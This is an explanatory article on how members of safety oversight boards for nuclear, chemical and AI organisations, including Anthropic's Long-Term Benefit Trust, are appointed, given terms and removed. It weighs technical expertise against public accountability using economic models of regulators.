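# Selecting and Removing Members of Safety Oversight Boards for Hazardous Industries and AI Developers

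## What safety oversight boards do and how members join and leave

A safety oversight board is a group of people, outside day-to-day management, who check the safety of a hazardous activity. Governments set up most of the older boards, for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and offshore oil. Some developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have since set up their own. The boards' powers differ widely. Some can refuse to license a reactor, while others can only publish reports on the causes of accidents such as tank explosions. Boards also differ in who picks the members, how long they serve and how they can be removed.

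### Five kinds of board

Regulators have the most power because they license an activity before it starts and can order the operator to change it or stop. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, took over the licensing work of the Atomic Energy Commission under *Establishment and transfers*, a section of the U.S. Code that dates from the NRC's creation in 1974. Its five members have one vote each, and a majority of those present decides. Three members make a quorum, so two votes can in principle settle a reactor licence.

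Investigators find out what went wrong and recommend changes. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, or Chemical Safety Board (CSB), investigates chemical releases that kill or seriously injure people or substantially damage property. It can summon witnesses and enter the site, but it cannot make a plant owner fix anything. Under the Chemical Safety Board's *Legislative Authority*, when the board sends a recommendation to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the agency's head must answer in writing within 180 days and give reasons for any refusal. Congress also barred litigants from using the board's conclusions in damages suits, presumably so that investigators could name a cause without deciding a lawsuit. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board similarly conducts investigations at US nuclear weapons sites and makes recommendations to the Secretary of Energy.

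Expert advisory committees advise the regulator, which makes the decisions. One example is the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation* requires it to review the safety studies and licence applications that the NRC refers to it and to report on the hazards.

Community boards represent people who live or work near the hazard. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, for example, Alaskans formed the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council to monitor the local oil terminal and its tankers. Boards like this usually advise, and many of their seats go to lay members, who serve as representatives of the public or a community rather than for their technical knowledge. A fisherman on a council that reviews tanker safety is a lay member.

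Company bodies get their powers from corporate charters and shareholdings. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, has three. Its board of directors governs the company and oversees the chief executive. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI* reported that two of the directors made up a safety and risk committee when the company filed to go public in October 2026. The third body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of financially disinterested trustees that elects a majority of the directors. The trust can also remove the directors it elects but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO*.

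### How members join

The appointing authority is the person or body with the legal power to put a member on the board. Often it is a government's executive branch acting alone. Under the Government of Canada's *Nuclear Safety and Control Act* (2012), the Governor in Council (in practice, the federal cabinet) appoints the members of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. The appointment clause does not require a vote in Parliament.

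The United States usually adds a step called confirmation, in which a legislature approves the nominee before they take office. President Biden nominated Sylvia Johnson and Stephen Owens to the CSB in April 2021, and the Senate confirmed them that December, according to *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Gains Two New Members* (2022), an article from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists.

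Voters rather than officials choose the members of some boards. In Texas, for example, they elect the three members of the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas despite its name.

Outside groups can also influence who becomes a member, from suggesting candidates to fully controlling a seat. The U.S. Code's *Establishment* section requires the president to arrange for the National Academy of Sciences to keep a list of people qualified to serve on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The list is meant to assist the president, who does not have to choose from it. In Prince William Sound, the member organisations, including towns and fishing groups, choose their own representatives.

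On a self-perpetuating board, such as Anthropic's trust, the sitting members choose their successors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's directors picked the first five trustees, and the trustees elect all later ones. In January 2026, the trust named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, as a member (Anthropic, 2026). The company's prospectus still describes a body of five, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

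However members are chosen, the rules are usually designed to exclude people with conflicts of interest, meaning financial, professional or personal ties that could bias their judgement. For example, members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board may not work for, or have a significant financial relationship with, the Department of Energy or its contractors, and NRC members may not hold any other job.

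### Terms and quorums

A term is the fixed length of an appointment. Five years is common in US safety law. Some boards stagger their terms so that the seats do not all fall vacant in the same year. At the NRC, for example, Congress gave the first five commissioners terms of one, two, three, four and five years, and every later term runs for five. Anyone who replaces a commissioner who leaves early serves only the rest of that commissioner's term. This keeps the terms staggered after a resignation or death, so one seat still comes up [every June 30](#), according to the American Nuclear Society's *The NRC*.

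The CSB's founding clause doesn't stagger the first members' terms or limit a replacement to the rest of the predecessor's term, and the board's terms have bunched together. Its only two members, Johnson and Owens, both began five-year terms in early 2022, so both terms should end in early 2027. AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026) reports that the board has had two confirmed members since July 2025, though the law provides for five.

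One remedy for vacancies is the holdover, a member who stays on after their term ends until a successor arrives. Congress allows this at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board only when the member's departure would leave the board without a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. The quorum is three at both that board and the NRC.

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has a more flexible quorum rule. *Board Order 028* (2026), an internal rulebook revised that June, sets the quorum at three members or, if fewer than three are in office, however many there are. A lone member may therefore approve investigation reports and safety recommendations, but may not change the board's rules, reorganise its offices or lay off staff by eliminating their jobs. The order also covers how the agency should run with no members. The CSB did have only one member from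 May 2020 until Johnson and Owens arrived.

### How members leave

Most departures need no decision by anyone. The term expires, or the member resigns.

An appointing authority that dislikes a member's work can wait for the term to end and choose someone else, usually without giving a reason. This can have the same effect as removal while drawing less attention. Members of the reactor safeguards committee serve four-year terms, normally no more than three, according to the NRC's *ACRS Membership* page, so a member may need the NRC to reappoint them twice. Shorter terms give the appointing authority more influence. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, and the company's public account of the trust includes no rule for removing a trustee mid-term, so the annual vote is the only publicly described way for the other trustees to drop one.

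Removal ends a member's service before the term expires. At-will removal can be for any reason or none, while for-cause removal is allowed only on stated grounds, such as neglect of duty or malfeasance (wrongdoing in office). For the NRC and the CSB, the grounds are inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. Congress used the same three for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydropower dams, and added the word "only" before them in the U.S. Code's *Appointment and administration* section. The wording of the statutes does not settle the constitutional question of whether such a list can still limit a US president's power to remove members.

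A board's chair may be removable from that post at will but from the board itself only for cause. The NRC's chairman holds the post "during the pleasure of the President", so a president can demote the chairman to ordinary commissioner at any time. Canada's cabinet ended Linda Keen's designation as president of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission but left her a member, and she later resigned from that seat too. She asked the Federal Court to quash the cabinet's decision. In *Keen v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2009), the judge dismissed her application, noting that the Act protects members "during good behaviour" but has no such wording for the president.

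Grounds for removal like neglect of duty apply to dysfunction, the persistent failure of a member or board to do its work, as when a commissioner skips meetings for a year. They do not obviously apply to disagreement about what is safe. A commissioner who reads every file and votes against every licence, with reasons, may be wrong but is doing the job.

Some bodies guard against hasty removals or rule changes by requiring a supermajority, a set share of votes above one half, such as two thirds. Anthropic's stockholders, for example, can change the trust without the trustees' consent with a large enough supermajority, and the required share rises as the trust gains power over the board.

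Finally, members can lose their seats when a board is abolished. When Congress replaced the Atomic Energy Commission with the NRC, the old commissioners needed a new appointment to serve on the NRC. A company can act faster than Congress, as Google did in 2019 when it dissolved an outside AI ethics council about a week after announcing it.

### Seven boards compared

| Board | Size | Term | Appointing authority | Removal rule | Source |
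|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 5 | 5 years, staggered | President, with Senate confirmation | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | U.S. Code, title 42, § 5841 |
| Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission | Up to 7 permanent members | Up to 5 years | Governor in Council | For cause | Government of Canada, section 10 of the Act |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | 5 | 5 years | President, with Senate confirmation | Only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | U.S. Code, title 42, § 7171 |
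| Chemical Safety Board | 5 | 5 years | President, with Senate confirmation | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | Chemical Safety Board, title 42, § 7412 |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | 5 | 5 years, staggered | President, with Senate confirmation | None in the founding section | U.S. Code, title 42, § 2286 |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Up to 15 | 4 years | The NRC | None in the appointment clause | U.S. Code, title 42, § 2039 |
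| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 5 | 1 year | Sitting trustees | None in the company's public account | Anthropic, company description |

### Why a board's power should shape its selection rule

On a board that can veto a licence, a member loyal to the industry may help a dangerous plant get approved. A member who is incompetent, or who opposes the industry whatever the evidence, may help keep a safe plant from ever opening, and overturning the veto may take a court ruling or a new law. Bad advice does less damage because the body that receives it can check it and reject it. Boards with a veto therefore need stronger safeguards. More than one institution should agree on each member, and no one should be able to dismiss a member over an unwelcome vote. For a committee that only advises, the same safeguards may add little except delay.

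The NRC and its advisory committee fit this reasoning well. The president nominates commissioners and a Senate majority must confirm them. No more than three commissioners may belong to one party, and the law lists grounds for removing them. The committee's members need only the NRC's approval.

The CSB and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board don't fit this pattern well. Neither can license a plant or shut one down, yet Congress required Senate confirmation for members of both, probably because of whom they criticise. The defence board examines sites that belong to the Department of Energy, and the CSB sends recommendations to the EPA and the Department of Labor. If those departments chose the members, they would be choosing their own critics. So a board may need protection because of whom it criticises as well as how much power it has. By that test, the reactor safeguards committee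 looks more exposed than it first seems, because its members are better placed to question a reactor design than to say that the NRC has grown lax.

The need for Senate confirmation may contribute to vacancies on the CSB. In May 2026, the EPA's inspector general listed the lack of a full board among the CSB's top management challenges, as AIHA reported. Canada's cabinet appoints members without a legislative vote, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Commission members* page lists all seven permanent seats as filled. This comparison is at best weak evidence that confirmation causes vacancies, since an American seat may be empty only because the president has not nominated anyone.

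Anthropic's trust is harder to classify. Its control over a majority of the directors gives it a great deal of power, even though it does not make decisions about models itself. The trustees' lack of a financial stake is a real safeguard, but no one outside the company and the trust has to approve their appointment. Congress required a stronger check on appointments to a board that can only make recommendations.

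## Weighing technical expertise against accountability to the public

Designers of an oversight board must decide how far its members should answer to the public. Accountable members, who must win re-election or reappointment by elected politicians, can lose their seats over an unpopular vote, while insulated members are protected from this. Insulation and expertise are separate choices, though designers often pair them. Texans could elect a petroleum engineer to their Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, and a president could give a long, protected term on a nuclear safety board to a party donor with no nuclear expertise.

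### The case for insulated experts

Few people can judge whether a reactor's emergency cooling will work, and voters are unlikely to identify them in an election. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) doubted that lack of expertise alone explains why politicians hand power to independent regulators. Politicians write very detailed tax law, and ministries and parliamentary committees routinely hire consultants. A minister could likewise hire a nuclear engineer. The scarcity of technical knowledge is therefore a good reason to employ experts as staff, but giving them votes on a board and protecting them from dismissal requires a further argument.

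Majone found that argument in credible commitment, a promise that others believe because the person making it cannot easily go back on it. Elected politicians hold power for a limited time, so they gain little from a policy that pays off after the next election, and they cannot stop the next majority from undoing it. Majone applied this to electricity and water companies. Once a company has built a plant, it cannot move it, so politicians can win votes by forcing prices below the long-run cost. Companies that expect this will invest too little, even in maintaining what they already have.

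The same reasoning applies to safety. An operator may have to pay now for a stronger containment building that will stand for forty years. It will do so more willingly if it expects the next government to hold its rivals to the same rule. That expectation is more reasonable when the regulator's members stay in office after the government changes.

Insulation also helps members resist pressure in individual cases. Majone recounted that the first head of Britain's National Rivers Authority, which policed water pollution, allegedly resigned because of pressure from a minister who did not want the authority to impose a strict discharge limit on a textile firm near the minister's constituency. A lenient limit would have immediately helped a few identifiable people, while any harm would have been spread among people downstream who might never have traced it to the decision.

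### The case for accountable members

A board cannot measure how much risk people ought to accept. Suppose engineers agree that a chemical plant has a one in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill fifty neighbours. A £20 million safety system would cut the chance to one in 100,000. Over forty years, the system would save about 0.18 lives on average. An engineer can do that sum, but has no special authority on whether one disaster that kills fifty people is worse than fifty separate deaths, or whether neighbours should bear a risk when the profits go to others.

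Value judgements also enter work that looks purely scientific. In *The Fifth Branch*, Jasanoff (1990) studied the scientists who advise US regulatory agencies and described them as a fifth branch of government. Jasanoff asks who should decide what counts as good science when scientific claims involve social factors and negotiation. *Expertise and Regulatory Science* later summarised her view that people draw the boundary between science and policy while giving advice, rather than in advance. For example, a committee that treats tumours in rats as a warning for humans is partly deciding how cautious to be.

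When scientists supply facts, other scientists can catch their mistakes. On questions of risk, the facts are often incomplete, and governments want a balanced opinion on matters outside anyone's exact field. Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, argued that holding people accountable for their judgement is different from holding them accountable for the truth. She distinguished the body of knowledge, the individual expert and the institution through which experts give advice, and argued that American debate concentrates on "good science" and neglects the institution. A board could pass every check on credentials and conflicts of interest and still have no answer for residents who ask why they should accept its judgement.

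Experts also tend to share a background with the people they oversee. Many learn about reactors or refineries by working in them, and much of the experience of building advanced AI is within the companies that develop it. A board member with this background may be captured, meaning that they serve the industry rather than the public. This can happen without bribery, because a person who has spent twenty years in an industry may regard its usual risks as normal.

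The last argument is about consent. John Locke held that a legislature gets its power from the people and cannot transfer it to anyone else. Modern constitutions allow delegation, but Majone conceded that politicians can transfer their powers without transferring their legitimacy, and thought this might sometimes be the greatest drawback of delegating. He also quoted Marver Bernstein, a 1950s critic of American independent commissions, who objected to "the substitution of the voice of the expert for the voice of the people".

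Majone proposed holding experts to account by means other than elections. A legislature can set a regulator's goals and budget, courts can review its decisions, and the law can require it to hold hearings and give reasons. He observed that European regulators were both less independent and less accountable to the public than American ones. British regulators, for example, had an incentive not to give reasons for their decisions, because courts could review any reasons they gave. So making a board less independent does not automatically make it more accountable.

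Adding more public voices has limits too. In *The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy*, Jasanoff warned that more knowledge and more participation do not by themselves show anyone how to decide, and that together they often produce discord. This is a problem for a board that must vote on a licence by a deadline.

### Maskin and Tirole's model of pandering

*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) examines when public decisions are better made by referendum, by an official who must face re-election (a "politician") or by an official who need not (a "judge"). The "judge" stands for any insulated official, including an appointed regulator.

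The model has two periods. In each, someone must choose between two actions, only one of which is right for the public. Voters don't know which is right, but they think one of them, the popular action, is more likely to be, and it is right with probability p. The official knows which action is right. With probability s the official has the same aims as the public, and otherwise wants the opposite. Both p and s are above one half. Each right decision is worth one point to the public, so the best possible score is two.

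A referendum always picks the popular action and scores 2p on average. A judge always takes the action he or she prefers and scores 2s on average. If p is 0.6 and s is 0.8 (illustrative figures), the referendum scores 1.2 and the judge 1.6.

The politician's score depends on how much officials value staying in office compared with leaving a legacy by making the choice they believe in. Maskin and Tirole divided the value of staying in office for the second period by the value of making the preferred choice now. If this ratio is above one, the politician panders to keep the job, choosing the popular action regardless of the evidence, and voters learn nothing about the politician's aims. The score is then p in the first period and s in the second, for a total of 1.4 with the same figures, which is lower than the judge's score.

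If the ratio is below one, politicians act on their own views, so voters can learn from their choices. An official who chose the popular action has an 86% chance of sharing the public's aims, up from 80%. The chance falls to 73% for an official who chose the unpopular action, so voters replace that official. The expected score is s[1 + s + 2p(1 − s)], or about 1.63. This is slightly better than the judge's 1.6, entirely because the election lets voters remove officials with bad aims, though they sometimes remove good ones too.

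Maskin and Tirole then added to their model a cost of finding out which action is right. An insulated official will pay for the research if the expected gain from getting the decision right exceeds that cost. A politician needs a larger gain, because a politician who follows research that supports the unpopular action may lose the job. A politician who panders needs only an opinion poll. Maskin and Tirole concluded that insulated officials are well suited to technical decisions, especially when voters know little and learn slowly whether a decision was right.

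However, they also concluded that elected officials should make the most important decisions. When a great deal is at stake, officials care more about their legacy and less about keeping their job, so they are less likely to pander, and elections can weed out bad officials. Licensing a reactor is both technical and important, so the two conclusions conflict. For most board work, the argument based on technical difficulty seems stronger. Members spend much of their time on inspections, renewals and small design changes, and few of these will seem important to their legacy, even if one later turns out to have mattered enormously.

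### What happens when voters learn too late

Elections work much better in the model if voters find out whether the first decision was right before they vote again. If the chance of this, q, multiplied by the ratio above is greater than one, even an official with bad aims may make the right choice for fear that voters will find out about a wrong one. Maskin and Tirole called this forward-looking pandering because the official is trying to please voters who will know more than they do now.

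When disasters are rare, voters are unlikely to discover a mistake before the next election. Suppose a wrong licensing decision creates a one in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, and elections come every four years. The chance that a disaster exposes the mistake before the next election is about 0.4%. Fear of exposure would then keep a badly motivated official honest only if staying in office were worth about 250 times as much to that official as making the choice he or she prefers, and few seats on a safety board are that attractive.

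The model also assumes that voters are equally likely to discover either kind of mistake. A disaster can show them that a board was too lenient, but no event shows them that a plant the board refused to license would have been safe. Even a disaster is poor evidence, since accidents can follow sound decisions, and a reckless decision may not lead to one for thirty years. Voters who judge by results will therefore often punish or reward boards for luck. And because the model awards one point for any right decision, it ignores that some mistakes kill thousands of people while others raise electricity bills.

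A later part of the paper divides the public into a majority and a minority with unequal stakes. Suppose a hazardous project has a 90% chance of bringing a net benefit of 1 and a 10% chance of harming its neighbours so badly that society loses 20. The majority likes the project either way, so a referendum approves it. The average result is 0.9 minus 2, a loss of 1.1, so society would do better to refuse every such project. Maskin and Tirole found that insulated officials do best when the danger to a minority is large enough. This is a reason for caution about state-wide elections to a safety board, because the people near the plant may be a small share of the voters. It leaves open whether local elections or reserved community seats would solve the problem.

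Another of the paper's results is that insulated officials should have less discretion than elected ones, because voters learn something useful from an elected official's choices and can act on it. A board that voters cannot remove should therefore have a narrow job, such as checking a plant against published safety criteria. Bodies that evaluate elected officials, such as the US General Accounting Office, are usually unelected themselves. The paper's tentative explanation is that an elected monitor would have the same incentive to pander and would do little to expose pandering in others.

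That answer suits boards that investigate and publish. An insulated board can alert voters to a bad decision before anyone dies by reporting near misses and ignored warnings, which raises q in the model. Reporting helps only if voters can then remove the person responsible, so an insulated board is most useful when it monitors accountable officials.

### Alesina and Tabellini's model of effort and talent

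Maskin and Tirole's insulated official has no boss to please, but in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2007) thought that top officials answer to the professional peers and future employers who judge their ability. In their model, a politician wants to win the next election, while a bureaucrat wants a reputation for talent.

The result of a policy is the sum of the official's ability, effort and luck. The official chooses how hard to work before knowing their own ability at the task. Everyone else sees only the result and cannot tell how much each part contributed. No contract can tie pay directly to results, so the official works only for re-election or reputation.

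The politician has to beat the result voters would expect from an average replacement, but gets no extra reward for beating it by a wide margin. The bureaucrat gains from every improvement in the result, because each one makes observers think a little better of the bureaucrat's talent. Observers discount the result if luck plays a large part in it.

Let V be the variance of ability among officials and N the variance of luck. The bureaucrat's reward for a little more effort is V/(V + N). The politician's reward is the height of a bell curve at its centre, 1/√(2π(V + N)). If V and N are both 1, the bureaucrat's reward is 0.50 and the politician's is 0.28. If V rises to 4, the bureaucrat's reward rises to 0.80 because results are now better evidence of ability. The politician's reward falls to 0.18 because the election depends more on how able the politician happens to be and less on effort.

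Alesina and Tabellini concluded that bureaucrats are better suited than politicians to difficult tasks, at which people's abilities vary widely. The advantage comes from bureaucrats' stronger incentive to appear talented, so they don't need to be more talented on average. Alesina and Tabellini also thought peer review strengthened the case for bureaucrats, because other specialists can evaluate technical work that voters cannot.

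They also looked at tasks that divide a benefit among groups. With three voters, a politician who needs two votes can split the benefit between two people and give the third nothing. A bureaucrat told to divide it fairly gives everyone a third, which voters prefer before they know who would be left out. If nobody can write or enforce such instructions, a bureaucrat may be worse than a politician. For a safety board, the corresponding question is whether the law can clearly define how much risk any one group of residents may bear.

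The model is less useful for rare disasters because luck dominates the record. If V stays at 1 and N rises to 9, the bureaucrat's reward for effort drops to 0.10 and the politician's to 0.13, which reverses their order. The exact crossing point depends on how much each official values the prize, which is set to one for both. Still, the bureaucrat's incentive shrinks faster as luck grows, and both approach zero. A bell curve also poorly describes a safety record with decades of no accidents followed by one catastrophe.

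The argument for experts could still hold if peers judge a board member's work by reading it rather than waiting for an accident. A good reactor engineer can tell a careful safety review from a careless one on the day it appears. But the model assumes that the people who judge the bureaucrat want what the public wants. A board member whose next job is likely to come from a plant operator has a reason to impress operators, who may value leniency. Limits on taking industry jobs after leaving a board would weaken that incentive, though they might also make recruitment harder.

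The second part of *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2008) covers officials with several tasks. It lists short-term thinking and vested interests with large stakes as reasons to choose bureaucrats. It favours politicians when the public's preferences are uncertain, when flexibility is valuable or when losers need compensation. A hazardous industry has nearly all of these features. It has powerful firms and distant risks, but also neighbours who may want compensation and a public that has never decided what risk it will accept.

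### A simple illustration of capture

These invented figures illustrate how much capture matters. An expert reads the evidence correctly with probability 0.9. A captured expert reads it equally well but does the opposite, and so is right with probability 0.1. An accountable member follows public opinion, which is right with probability 0.6.

Suppose insulated experts are right 90% of the time if uncaptured and 10% if captured, while members accountable to the public are right 60% of the time. If 80% of experts are uncaptured, insulated experts are right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, well above 60%. If only 60% are uncaptured, the figure is 58%, slightly below 60%. The two approaches are equally accurate when 62.5% of experts are uncaptured. Under these assumptions, a designer who favours insulated experts has to believe that the selection process can keep the share of captured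 experts below 37.5%.

| Share of experts uncaptured | Insulated expert is right | Accountable member is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 60% |
| 62.5% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 58% | 60% |

If five experts vote independently and each is right 58% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time, so the board is more accurate than public opinion even though a single expert is not. That gain disappears if the same industry has captured the members, because they will then make the same mistakes. Appointing members from different careers, or through different appointing authorities, makes shared mistakes less likely.

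Counting right answers can also hide the mistakes that matter most. A real captured expert would probably approve everything rather than do the opposite of the evidence. If 90 of 100 plant applications are safe and 10 are dangerous, that expert is right 90 times. An honest expert who judges each application with 90% accuracy is also right 90 times on average, but wrongly rejects nine safe plants and approves one dangerous plant, while the captured expert approves all ten dangerous ones.

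### What the statistical studies measure

*Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) compares elected and appointed utility regulators using data from many US states. As Maskin and Tirole reported, retail customers paid lower electricity prices in states that elected their regulators. The proposed explanation is that a separate election lets voters judge the regulator on utility policy alone. When a governor appoints the regulator, voters must also judge the governor on schools, taxes and everything else, so few will change their vote over electricity bills, while the utility companies care a great deal about the appointment.

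This is evidence that elections can make regulators more attentive to consumers, but not that they make plants safer. Low prices may come from cutting excess profits, but Majone's account of utility investment suggests that they can also mean less maintenance. States that elect regulators may also differ from other states in other ways. Guerriero (2008), in *Accountability in Government and Regulatory Policies*, modelled the choice between the two methods and predicted that a switch to elections is more likely where gathering information about firms' costs is less efficient. If so, part of the difference in outcomes may come from the conditions that led a state to choose elections.

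A study of judges gives more direct evidence that facing re-election affects behaviour. Besley and Payne (2003) found that people filed more employment discrimination charges in states where judges faced re-election. Among states that appointed judges, those with life terms had the fewest charges. Besley and Payne attributed the difference to incentives rather than to the kind of person who becomes a judge, and Maskin and Tirole cited the study to support their theory. But the number of charges doesn't show which courts decided cases correctly.

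India has two national commissions that distribute money to the states, one independent of politics and one made up of politicians and members of the government. According to Alesina and Tabellini, Khemani (2005) found that the independent commission's transfers followed stated goals of fairness more closely. This result may not apply to safety, because a rule for sharing out money is easier to check than a judgement about whether a pressure vessel will crack.

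None of these studies measures accident rates. Deaths from major accidents are too rare, and boards too few, for a simple comparison to show much. Researchers could learn more from more common problems such as leaks, worker injuries and overdue repairs. US state utility commissions might be a good place to start, since many regulate local gas pipeline safety as well as prices, and states choose the commissioners in different ways. Such a study would have to account for the age of the pipes and the possibility that a stricter commission records more leaks because it inspects more thoroughly.

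### Dividing the decision

Technical experts and politicians accountable to voters can make different parts of a decision. Alesina and Tabellini cite the United Kingdom as an example of this division, since politicians choose the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. A legislature could similarly set the highest risk that a plant may impose on its neighbours and leave an expert board to decide whether a given design meets the limit. Voters would keep control over how much risk is acceptable, and board members could refuse a popular project without worrying about losing their seats.

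Jasanoff's work shows why a legislature cannot keep value judgments out of the board's technical work by setting the risk limit itself. Inflation is reported monthly, but nobody can observe a one in 100,000 chance of an explosion, so the board must estimate it. The board must decide which accidents to include, how far to trust the operator's data and what to do when two methods disagree. Each choice can move the estimate above or below the limit, and each involves a judgment about how cautious to be. Jasanoff has argued for understanding even technical policy-making in terms of its political foundations.

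The division is still worth making, because it narrows the area in which experts exercise judgement alone. Within that area, a law could require the board to publish each assumption it made where the evidence was insufficient, along with the reasons of any member who disagreed. Other engineers could then check the calculations, and legislators who disliked the board's assumptions could change the risk limit, or the instructions on how cautious to be, without dismissing anyone for a vote. Lay members could also ask during deliberations why the experts had chosen one assumption over another. To do that well, they would need their own technical adviser. Otherwise they would have to rely on explanations from the colleagues they were questioning.

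## Appointing members through government: qualifications, nomination, conflicts and terms

Once a government has decided how expert and how insulated a board should be, it must write rules to produce one. For an appointed board, officials write the qualifications, find candidates, screen them for conflicts of interest, nominate, confirm, set terms and fill vacancies, roughly in that order. Strict rules at the early steps cause problems later. For example, a tough conflict rule reduces the number of candidates, which can leave seats empty for so long that the board loses its quorum.

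### Writing the qualifications

Congress asks little of NRC commissioners beyond US citizenship. It asks more of CSB members, whom the president should choose for their technical qualifications, professional standing and knowledge of fields such as accident reconstruction, toxicology and safety engineering. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has the strictest requirements of the three. The U.S. Code requires its members to be civilians and "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety" with demonstrated competence relevant to independent investigation and oversight.

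The requirement about investigation and oversight is easy to overlook. An expert in plutonium chemistry may never have challenged a plant manager's account of a leak. A legislature that wants both skills could ask for evidence of each, such as ten years of work in nuclear safety and a leading role in at least one inspection or accident investigation.

Specific wording also makes the clause easier to apply. A senator's aide can verify that a nominee has ten years of experience, but not that the nominee is "respected". But fixed criteria exclude unusual candidates who might do the job well. An aviation accident investigator, for example, could be a good member of a chemical safety board without having worked at a chemical plant.

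Drafters must also decide whether to set qualifications for each member or for the board as a whole. Five reactor physicists could all meet the DNFSB's standard, leaving nobody on the board who understands how tired operators make mistakes. A law could reserve one seat for a specialist in human factors and another for one in emergency planning. But on a five-member board, a reserved seat may stay empty until the right specialist is willing to serve. Reserved seats are more practical on larger bodies, such as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which can have up to 15 members.

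### Finding candidates

The DNFSB and the reactor safeguards committee find members differently. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of people qualified to serve on the DNFSB, and the president can consult or ignore it. A standing list is useful because names are available as soon as a seat is vacant, and scientists outside the White House have already reviewed them. Congress could strengthen the list, while leaving the choice to the president, by requiring a written explanation for any nominee not on it.

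The safeguards committee advertises for new members. In April 2026 it asked the NRC's commissioners for permission to look for one, and they agreed (Safford, 2026). The NRC then published a call for résumés with a deadline of 30 July (NRC, 2026). The deadline fell 98 days after the commissioners' approval, and no one could compare the full set of applicants until then. An open call is slower than a standing list, but it reaches people whom neither the commissioners nor the academy would have thought of.

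The working conditions affect who applies. PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust* (2026) puts the commitment at about 100 days a year, with pay for no more than 130 days, so the work is paid despite the title. Someone in mid-career would need an employer willing to release them for about two days a week. That probably favours retired engineers, academics and independent consultants.

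### Screening for conflicts of interest

The DNFSB's ban on ties to the Department of Energy and its contractors covers only current ties. An engineer could leave a contractor on Friday and join the board on Monday without violating the ban. The law also does not define a "significant" financial relationship, so someone has to decide whether a small pension from a contractor counts. Other federal ethics rules fill some of these gaps.

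A cooling-off period is a minimum wait between an industry job and a board seat, in either direction. A wait before joining gives candidates time to sell shares and lose some of a former employer's habits. A wait after leaving gives members less reason to please a future employer. Either can deter good candidates. A two-year ban on industry work may end a 45-year-old engineer's career, though it is a minor inconvenience to a 68-year-old professor. Governments could pay former members for part of the wait, which would cost little compared with a bad licensing decision.

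Each appointment rule may look reasonable on its own, but together the rules can leave very few candidates for a particular speciality. As an invented example, suppose 400 people in a country have the knowledge to judge a reactor design. If 240 of them work for operators or contractors and another 60 left such jobs within the past three years, a ban on current ties and a three-year cooling-off period leave 100. If one in four of those would accept a government salary and a public confirmation hearing, 25 candidates remain.

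The DNFSB's rule also excludes current staff of the main nuclear weapons laboratories, because contractors run the laboratories for the Department of Energy. Many of the people who understand weapons plants best therefore have to leave their jobs before they can serve. Former regulators are another source of members, but people without industry ties often have other ties. One safeguards committee member, whom the NRC introduced in January 2026, has a doctorate in geotechnical earthquake engineering and spent seven years at the NRC, where she led research on earthquakes and tsunamis and wrote official guidance. Her background is excellent preparation for judging seismic risk, but she may have to advise on methods she helped to write.

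An alternative to excluding people is recusal, in which a member stays out of decisions that involve a personal interest. Recusal keeps more experts available but can leave the board without a quorum, especially when seats are already vacant. If each member must sit out one case in five, independently of the others, a full board of five will have the three members it needs for a quorum in 94% of cases. If two seats are vacant, all three remaining members must be available, which happens in 51% of cases.

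This suggests that the rules should depend on the job. A full-time board that decides on licences should exclude people with current ties and impose a cooling-off period, because its members will deal with the same few companies repeatedly. A part-time advisory committee can rely more on disclosure and recusal, because it usually has more members to cover for those who are recused, and a ban on all outside work would limit it mainly to retired candidates.

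### Nominations and party caps

A party cap limits how many members may belong to one political party. The limit is three of five at both the NRC and the DNFSB, so a full board includes at least two people from outside the president's party. The cap is meant to stop a president from filling a board with loyalists.

Control can still change hands quickly under the cap. If a new president inherits a board with three members from the opposing party and two from their own, replacing one opponent with a member of their own party reverses the majority. The cap also does not guarantee the other party any seats. A president could nominate three members of one party, leave the other two seats empty and still have a lawful board with a quorum. A legislature could prevent this by adding that no appointment may leave one party with more than two thirds of the occupied seats, except when only one seat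 is occupied.

Party is also a poor guide to a person's views on safety. Two engineers from opposite parties may agree about a reactor's cooling system, and a president may find a member of the other party who shares the administration's view of regulation. The cap further shrinks the pool of candidates, because once the president's party holds three of the five seats, its supporters cannot fill the other two, however well they know the subject. The case for a cap is therefore stronger for a board that decides how much risk is acceptable than for one that only investigates what went wrong.

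US law rarely forces a president to nominate anyone, but Congress has tried to speed up nominations to the DNFSB. Within 180 days after a member's term ends, the president must either send the Senate a nominee or send its Armed Services Committee a report that explains the delay and sets out a plan to nominate someone within 90 days. If no nominee follows, the president must report again at least every 90 days.

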